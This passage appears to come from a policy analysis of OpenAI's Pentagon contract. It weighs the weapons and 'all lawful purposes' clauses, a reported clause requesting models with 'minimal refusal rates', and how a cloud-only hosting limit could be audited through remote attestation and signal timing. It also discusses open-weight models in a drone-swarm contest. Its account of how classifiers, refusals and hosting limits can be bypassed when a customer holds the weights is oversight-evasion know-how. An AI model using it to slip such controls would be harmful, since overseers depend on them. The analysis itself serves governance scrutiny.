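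A classifier also protects only if its alerts reach someone who can act on them. Claude Gov's monitor might have scored a forbidden request as very high risk without Anthropic finding out. OpenAI has not said publicly who receives its alerts in the classified network, or whether its classifiers can block a request or only record it.

### The published clauses

OpenAI published only excerpts from its contract, so a clause missing from them may appear in the unpublished text. The excerpts are still the best evidence of what the Pentagon agreed to, and their limits on weapons are weaker than the red lines OpenAI describes.

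Under the opening terms, the Pentagon "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", provided the use is consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, so that condition hardly limits it. OpenAI could argue that its safety stack is one of the protocols, but classifiers written for a new deployment may not count as "well-established".

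The clause on weapons forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI's red line is broader and rules out any use of the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. Under the clause, the Pentagon could use the model to direct such a weapon if no rule required human control. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* identified this as the main difference from Anthropic, which wanted a ban covering even uses the government considered lawful.

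The words "human control" also cause a problem because the central standard in Directive 3000.09 is appropriate human judgment, which a commander can exercise when deciding where and when to release a weapon. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive never requires human control in the contract's sense, so the clause does not apply to a weapon that has passed the directive's review. OpenAI could reply that the parties must have meant the directive's standard, because otherwise the clause would have almost no effect. OpenAI's reading is probably the better one, but even under it the clause adds little to what the directive already requires.

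The next sentence cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. It doesn't ban AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, but requires any such use to go through "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. This requirement is slightly surprising in a contract whose hosting terms supposedly make fully autonomous weapons impossible, though lawyers often include safeguards they don't expect to need. It would also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which OpenAI never claimed to exclude.

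The published clauses don't mention hosting, but OpenAI's FAQ refers to a cloud deployment "covered in our contract", which suggests that the contract lists cloud deployment among the services the Pentagon has bought. If the Pentagon bought only cloud access, OpenAI could decline to supply a version for drones, and they could amend the contract later to add one. A requirement to keep the model in the cloud would go further, because it would also forbid the Pentagon to move a copy already inside its network.

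The distinction matters more in a classified cloud than on OpenAI's own servers, where the Pentagon would have no copy of the model to move. If the government runs the classified cloud, it might connect a field server to the same network. Whether that server counted as "cloud" would depend on a definition that nobody has published.

### Whether the law is frozen at signing

The contract permits "all lawful purposes", so what it allows depends on whether "lawful" means lawful in February 2026 or on the day of use. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that its systems must meet those standards even if the rules later change. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said the company had intended the phrase to mean the law applicable at signing.

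The Astral Codex Ten guest post called this a highly non-standard interpretation, and a lawyer consulted for the post agreed. The post pointed out that the permission for all lawful purposes has no date, and said that later clauses don't appear to override it automatically. At best, it argued, the dated reference to the directive would contradict the undated permission once the rules changed.

The date is OpenAI's best evidence, but it may also count against the company. Because the parties tied one rule to a date, a court could infer that they left the other phrases undated on purpose. The dated sentence also concerns testing, while the ban on independently directing weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date. The part of the contract closest to OpenAI's red line therefore seems the most likely to change with the policy.

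The June memorandum ordered a revision of the directive, so during the contract the Pentagon could rewrite it to let a commander send out drones for a day without any control over their choice of targets. On OpenAI's reading, the 2023 standards would still apply to its models. The critics read the clause as permitting this use, because no policy would require human control any longer, although the drones might still need testing to the 2023 standard.

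OpenAI's statement about its intention would carry more weight if the Pentagon had confirmed it. Parties can agree to give a phrase an unusual meaning, but one party's private understanding is usually not enough. The simplest way to end the dispute would be to publish the clause that fixes the date for the whole contract, if the contract has one.

### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract", though it does not expect this to happen. To do so, it would have to find out about the breach and show that the use broke the terms, even though the Pentagon might consider that use lawful, and then someone would have to turn the model off.

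Anthropic's evidence suggests that the developer may not control the last step. If OpenAI's model runs in the same way, ending the contract would end the Pentagon's right to use the model and its supply of new versions, but the copy in the classified cloud would keep working until someone with access removed it. OpenAI's engineers would presumably also leave, and the company would lose its best view of what the model was doing. The published clauses don't include a duty to delete the model.

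The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, even though it wanted the model gone. It would have less reason to hurry with a model it wanted to keep.

A developer must also expect the Pentagon to retaliate. Anthropic refused a contract change and offered to help with the move to another supplier, but the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. A court held in August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, which should reassure other developers a little. But MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court in Washington that the ruling did not affect a second designation, which rests on a different law.

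OpenAI could also wait for the agreement to expire. The end date has moved from June 2026 to June 2027, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. Declining to renew would be easier to defend than accusing the Pentagon of a breach, but a forbidden use could continue for months before the agreement ended.

### The released contract papers

In September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the four companies' prototype deals of July 2025 and later changes to them. They include one agreement on classified networks, OpenAI's of 27 February.

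The articles don't report any clause that limits the models to the cloud or keeps them off edge devices. This is only weak evidence that no such clause exists, because the government blacked out much of the text. A term on hosting could be in the blacked-out "System Oversight" section or among the descriptions of new services, which the government withheld as military or commercial secrets. Searching the full text for "edge", "cloud" and "tactical" would settle the matter, but only the Pentagon and OpenAI can do that.

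The oversight section is modestly good news for OpenAI because the parties put something about oversight in writing, and The Intercept found no similar section in the documents from Google or xAI. However, the comparison may be unfair because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks.

All four companies' contracts also mention refining frontier models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". These systems need not be weapons, and a model could help design or test them from a data centre. The phrase still shows that the Pentagon was interested in using frontier models with autonomous machines well before the dispute of February 2026.

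The most contested clause concerns refusals. A version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003 called for the company to deliver "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

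OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language, that the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase when OpenAI objected. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. The government changed its account several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow at some point.

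Bliss's denial is also narrower than Evans's, because it would still be true if an earlier contract had contained the phrase and a later one had replaced it. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. OpenAI's account is plausible, since negotiators often exchange drafts with the same number, so the signed P00003 could differ from the released one. Publishing the signed text would prove it. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refused.

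The clause is relevant to hosting because refusals are the only safeguard that stays with the weights. If a model seldom refuses, its safety inside a classified cloud depends almost entirely on classifiers and staff, which the government can exclude. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant little or no safeguards. The clause could also mean removing only the refusals that get in the way of military work. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for drone strikes, and a military customer would find many such refusals useless, as the health agency did with the refusals it encountered. A model without them could still refuse to operate a weapon autonomously. OpenAI said in February that it was not supplying models with the "guardrails off", which is consistent with either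 reading.

It is also unclear which version of the agreement was in force in early March. OpenAI published its additions on surveillance on 2 March, but the revised agreement had still not been formally signed the next day, according to Axios's sources, cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The additions may have needed a separate amendment to the agreement of 27 February.

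### Making a hosting limit checkable

Outsiders currently have to take OpenAI's word that its models stay in the cloud. A better arrangement would start with an explicit contract clause, which the parties could publish without revealing anything about operations. The clause would list the approved data centres, at least by a code that an inspector could look up, and forbid copying the weights elsewhere. It would also have to cover altered copies, since a compressed or retrained version is most likely to fit on a vehicle. It should specify whether a server in a truck counts as cloud and require the Pentagon to delete every copy when the contract ends.

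Someone other than OpenAI and the unit using the model should then check that the parties obey the clause. Secrecy makes this harder but not impossible. The Pentagon's inspector general already has cleared staff, and a private auditor could obtain clearance. An auditor could compare the machines that hold the weights with the approved list, read the records of who copied what, and test whether the classifiers' alerts reach someone at OpenAI. The public might see only a short statement on whether the auditor found a breach, but that would still be much better than a company's assurance about its own contract.

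An auditor can confirm that the known copies of a model are in the right places, but can't easily rule out others. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and inspecting the listed data centres won't reveal a copy on a machine elsewhere that nobody disclosed.

Hardware can help with this problem. Some recent data-centre chips, including Nvidia's, contain a secret key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The chip uses the key to sign a report on its identity and the software it is running, and the manufacturer's records let others check the signature. Engineers call this remote attestation. A developer can combine it with encryption in four steps:

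1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its premises.
2. A chip in the data centre sends a signed report to a key server.
3. The key server checks that the chip is on the approved list and is running the approved software.
4. If so, it releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

A drone's computer would not be on the list of approved chips, so it could not decrypt a copy of the model file. The approved software could include the classifiers, which would prevent anyone from running the model without them. In an isolated cloud, the key server would have to be inside the enclosure, because the chips can't contact the developer. Whoever ran that server would then control the hosting limit. If the Pentagon could add chips to the list on its own, the hardware would enforce whatever limit the Pentagon chose, even if it differed from the contract.

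Attestation identifies the chip but doesn't show where it is. A trusted server at a known place can set a limit on that by timing the chip's signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 0.2 milliseconds means the chip is within 30 kilometres of the server, and a reply after 2 milliseconds means it is within 300. Network delays and the time the chip needs to sign its reply loosen these limits in practice. The method could show that a chip has not left the country or gone to a distant front, but not whether it is in a data centre rack or in a truck parked outside.

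Cloud companies already rent out machines with attestation, mainly to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company. Proof of location is less developed, and most of the interest in it comes from people who want to track exported chips. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or the Pentagon uses either technique to enforce a hosting limit.

Both techniques also assume that the key stays inside the chip. Security researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors after getting physical access to the machines, and the operator of a classified data centre already has that access. Attestation would therefore work better against careless copying or a unit acting without permission than against a determined government. It also has to be in place from the start, because once an unencrypted copy of the weights exists inside the enclosure, nobody outside can prove where it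 went.

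## Who else can supply a model for the platform

A hosting limit covers only the models in that contract, even if an auditor checks it every month. The Pentagon can buy from another developer or download a model whose weights are public. Its contest for voice-controlled drone swarms attracted entries using models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's part in the contest relied on a model that anyone can download.

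### The drone-swarm contest

The Pentagon opened the contest on 13 January 2026, with up to $100 million in awards. It wanted an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch input into instructions for many kinds of uncrewed vehicle, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Companies had until 25 January to enter. Those that fail a round are eliminated, and those that do well can move straight to follow-on contracts.

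The organisers planned five phases over six months, beginning with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. One of the Pentagon's sample commands was to move a group of uncrewed boats five kilometres east. But the later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", so the Pentagon evidently wanted software that could take part in an attack.

Two of OpenAI's partners included its open-weight model in their bids, and the Pentagon selected both, according to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI did not enter its own bid. Applied Intuition led one of the bids and would provide the interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI would provide the software that controls the drones. People familiar with the plan said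 OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority over targeting. One of them said OpenAI would provide only its open model, not its most advanced ones, and might help install it.

Several people familiar with the contest, including defence officials, thought it important to limit generative AI to translation, but translating an order can involve deciding what it means. "Move five kilometres east" leaves little to decide, but "search the valley for launchers" doesn't specify which drones should go, what route to take or what counts as a launcher. If the language model fills in these details, it is planning the mission. A diagram in Applied Intuition's bid put OpenAI's software in a box labelled "Orchestrator", between the human operator and the machines. The label may only be loose wording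 in a sales document, but the limit on OpenAI's role depends on how other companies build the rest of the system.

The other developers' bids were more ambitious, or ended sooner.

| Developer | Reported role in the bid | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Open-weight model in two partners' bids, to translate commands | The Pentagon selected both bids |
| SpaceX and xAI | Work across the whole project | The Pentagon selected the bid |
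| Google | Technology for directing swarms by voice | The Pentagon selected the bid, but Google withdrew |
| Anthropic | Claude, to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet | The Pentagon did not select the bid |

SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were reportedly collaborating on every part of their entry, while OpenAI had a narrower role, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Musk signed an open letter in 2015 warning about autonomous weapons.

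*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, UAS Vision's repost of a Bloomberg article, reports that Google told the government on 11 February that it was leaving. Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Several Google workers on the project were disappointed.

Anthropic submitted its bid while it was arguing with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a person familiar with the bid said Anthropic did not think the bid crossed its red line, because a human could still monitor the swarm and stop it. Claude would not have chosen targets or made decisions about weapons. Anthropic also wanted a joint research programme with the Pentagon on developing and testing autonomous weapons safely. Bloomberg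 could not find out why the bid failed.

Anthropic's red line depends heavily on how the company defines autonomy. The Pentagon would count a swarm that chose its own targets under human supervision as autonomous, but such a swarm might not cross Anthropic's line, which concerns weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely. Anthropic's bid apparently didn't propose removing humans entirely.

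The contest has taken longer than planned. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced progress but no winners and said it would publish the results when the contest ends, Newsroom America reported. Evaluators had run live tests on entries, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The list of companies still competing is not public, so OpenAI's model may or may not have been run on a real vehicle.

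### Open-weight models and the cloud-only promise

OpenAI announced its cloud-only agreement ten days after the report on its role in the contest. The agreement doesn't conflict with that role, because it covers the models that OpenAI hosts for the Pentagon, and the bids used a model that OpenAI had already given away. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download free and alter, according to AFP's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025). The smaller one would fit on a robot's computer. A contractor could therefore run gpt-oss inside an armed vehicle without OpenAI breaking its Pentagon agreement.

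OpenAI's spokesperson said that if the Pentagon chose one of the partners, OpenAI would make sure that any use of its tools followed its usage policies. OpenAI has some influence over a partner that wants help with installation or future business, but very little over a company that downloads the weights without contacting it.

Before the release, OpenAI tested what a hostile user might achieve by retraining the larger model. It trained one version for biological and chemical misuse and another for cyberattacks, and concluded that neither reached the level it calls "High" capability. These tests provide little evidence about drones. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, partly because existing open models already came close on most of the tests. That is a reasonable way to judge a release, but the same reasoning weakens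 the case for a hosting limit, because withholding weights is less useful when someone else offers a comparable model.

The American military and its contractors quickly took an interest in gpt-oss. WIRED reported in November 2025 that they saw the models as a route to secure systems that work offline and that they could customise, according to CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025). (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University, and one of its analysts commented for the WIRED article.) The company EdgeRunner trained the smaller model further for military users and runs it on the user's own device. Its product answers questions about documents, translates and edits text, which are very different tasks from flying a drone. But the customer has the model on the device, without a data centre or the developer's monitoring, which a cloud-only term is supposed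 to prevent.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details.

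Emil Michael cited the dispute with Anthropic as a reason the Pentagon has so many suppliers. He said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that the department had deliberately sought open-source models, proprietary models and infrastructure. Any single developer's restrictions therefore matter less to the department, because if it dislikes a condition on one model, it can use another supplier's for that work.

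The announcement says where the companies will deploy their models, but not whether the models must stay there. Senator Warren complained in July that Congress had seen no meaningful details of the contracts and asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms. The table lists the public information about hosting.

| Company | What it supplies | Public information on hosting |
| --- | --- | --- |
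| OpenAI | Its closed models | OpenAI says cloud only |
| Google | Gemini, its closed model | Access over classified networks; no reported ban on edge use |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Grok, its closed model | On the classified cloud; no reported ban on edge use |
| Nvidia | Nemotron, a family of open models | The customer can hold the weights |
| Reflection | Open models | Anyone can download the weights of its first model |
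| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Mainly data centres and cloud services, with some models | Classified clouds; no reported ban on edge use |

The absence of a reported ban is weak evidence that none exists, because most of the contract text is secret. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as covering classified cloud networks, but this may only describe the service it sells. Edwards (2026) noted in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that Oracle runs ten cloud regions for the American government and its customers. A cloud company also has little reason to forbid its customers from using somebody else's model at the edge.

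Nvidia and Reflection matter most for on-board use, since a customer with a copy of the weights can decide where to run them. Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify for specific defence uses, according to TechSpot. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* presents control over the weights and the deployment environment as an advantage for government customers. Palantir plans to run Nemotron on systems cut off from outside networks. Nvidia also makes the Jetson Thor on-board computer, so a robot builder can get both the model and the hardware from one company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says open models improve security because people can examine them. That is a fair point about finding flaws, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to restrict use.

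Reflection, a start-up founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, had not released any model when it signed its agreement, and Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen it. Reflection announced its first model, Beam, in October, and then published the weights and post-training recipes (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). Post-training is when developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The recipes would presumably make Beam easier to adapt, including for military work.

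Reflection says Beam scores about as well on reasoning tests as GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). That would make Beam the best American open model, though slightly behind the top Chinese ones, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. The scores are Reflection's own, and nobody has shown that Beam can direct a drone. Even so, by late October the Pentagon could download a competitive model that in May it could only hope Reflection would produce.

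### Google's terms

More is known about Google's contract than about most of the others. In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. OpenAI's published clause refers only to directing autonomous weapons and does not explicitly mention choosing targets beforehand.

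Google's terms are weaker in other respects. "Should not" sounds more like advice than a prohibition, and the contract doesn't define "appropriate". Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported that the contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it has full discretion over its safety stack. About 600 Google employees had urged their chief executive to reject all classified work, arguing that only refusal could guarantee that Google had no part in harmful uses.

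Google refused to help build a drone-swarm controller but supplied a general model, Gemini, for any lawful purpose. A company can reasonably treat these differently, since building a weapon's controls contributes more directly to the weapon than selling a model with many possible uses. But the buyer can undo much of this distinction, because engineers on a classified network could ask Gemini to help write the software that Google declined to build. Google had also released Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models, a few weeks before signing the supply agreement. Like OpenAI, it has no technical way to keep its open models out of drones.

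### Drone makers and foreign suppliers

Defence companies, not frontier developers, supply much of the software on military drones. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Pentagon had ordered 14,000 drones from Neros Technologies and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy through Drone Dominance, a competition for cheap drones. Neros says its drone can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, even where communications fail. Because an operator selects the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under the directive, but it already has the on-board guidance that a hosted model cannot provide.

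Jamison (2026) reported in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that the Pentagon chose 25 companies, from a record 133 submissions, for a trial of autonomous systems in Florida in June. They included Anduril, Shield AI, Scout AI, Noda AI and the German defence company Helsing. None of the 25 needs OpenAI's permission to put its own model on a drone. Some would only observe the trial, and the Pentagon said it would maintain human oversight.

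Helsing's place on the list also shows that the Pentagon can look to Europe for on-board autonomy. France's Mistral AI is another possible source because it publishes the weights of small and large models.

China has several strong suppliers of open models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. American forces would probably avoid them for security and political reasons, which is part of the case for Reflection. China's armed forces have no such reason to avoid them, and American contracts don't bind them. They can also download American open models. A hosting limit can't keep capable models out of all autonomous weapons while open models of similar quality are available. Foreign suppliers matter much less if the purpose of the limit is to control what American forces do with one company's model.

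### How long a limit withholds a capability

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. This gives a rough idea of how long a hosting limit can keep a given capability off a platform that has enough computing power, such as a ship. The military would need time to adapt and test a model with or without the limit, so the delay is:

delay = gap to the best unrestricted model + time to adapt that model − time to adapt the restricted model

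Suppose either model takes nine months to adapt. Without the limit, the military could use the frontier model nine months after its release. With the limit, it would wait four months for a comparable open model and then spend nine months adapting it, so the limit would delay it by four months. If the open model took only six months to adapt, perhaps because engineers had already worked with an earlier version, the delay would be only one month.

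Four months is also too long an estimate if another closed developer offers an equally good model without a hosting limit. If xAI or Google caught up with OpenAI in one month and agreed to on-board use, OpenAI's limit would delay the military by one month, all else being equal. The delay would be the full four months only if every leading closed developer refused on-board use. It is not public whether xAI or Google would agree.

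The delay could be longer on a small drone, which can't run the best open models. An older Epoch AI estimate put models that can run on a single graphics card 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and a drone's computer is usually weaker than such a card. A developer willing to help could distil a small version of its newest model for the drone much sooner. A limit that also ruled out this help could therefore withhold a capability for most of a year, although the drone might not need one that advanced.

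These figures come from general tests, so the practical gap may be longer. The gap also depends on a few companies continuing to publish weights, and it could grow quickly if the leading Chinese developers stopped.

A few months is a short time in weapons development. The drone-swarm contest, for example, was planned for six months and by November had already run about four months over. But open models fall behind again with each new generation, so a military that relied on them would always be somewhat behind one with the newest closed models on board.

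### What a limit can still achieve

A developer may have good reason to refuse a use even if another company will supply the model. People ordinarily think it wrong to help with something they consider reckless, whether or not someone else would help. The developer's employees may also leave if it takes part. Google's exit didn't stop the contest, but it meant Google's engineers weren't building the controller.

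Google's withdrawal from Project Maven suggests that one supplier's refusal may change little for the military. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project, which used AI to analyse drone video, and Google let the contract lapse. Palantir took over the work, and the programme has since grown to about $13 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Google avoided further work on a project its staff had rejected, but gave up its chance to influence how the system developed. Supporters of refusal can argue that Google might have had little influence anyway, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests they may be right.

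OpenAI's case for its limit is weaker on these grounds than Google's case for leaving the contest, because OpenAI's model was used in it. OpenAI could reasonably argue that translating commands is acceptable work and that an old, small model contributes less than its best one. But a company that wanted to avoid contributing to autonomous weapons would also need a policy on its open models. It could refuse to help weapons makers install them, or write a licence that forbids this use. The licence would give American contractors, but not an enemy, legal reasons to comply.

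A cloud-only limit might achieve the most by setting a norm. If OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all refused to put their best models on board weapons, the military would have to rely on open or specialised models and explain why it wanted something that every leading developer considered unsafe. Altman seemed to want something like this in February, when he asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies, Bloomberg reported. There is no public sign that any of the other seven companies has accepted a cloud-only term. The Pentagon has also made a norm harder to establish by seeking suppliers whose models it can run wherever it likes.
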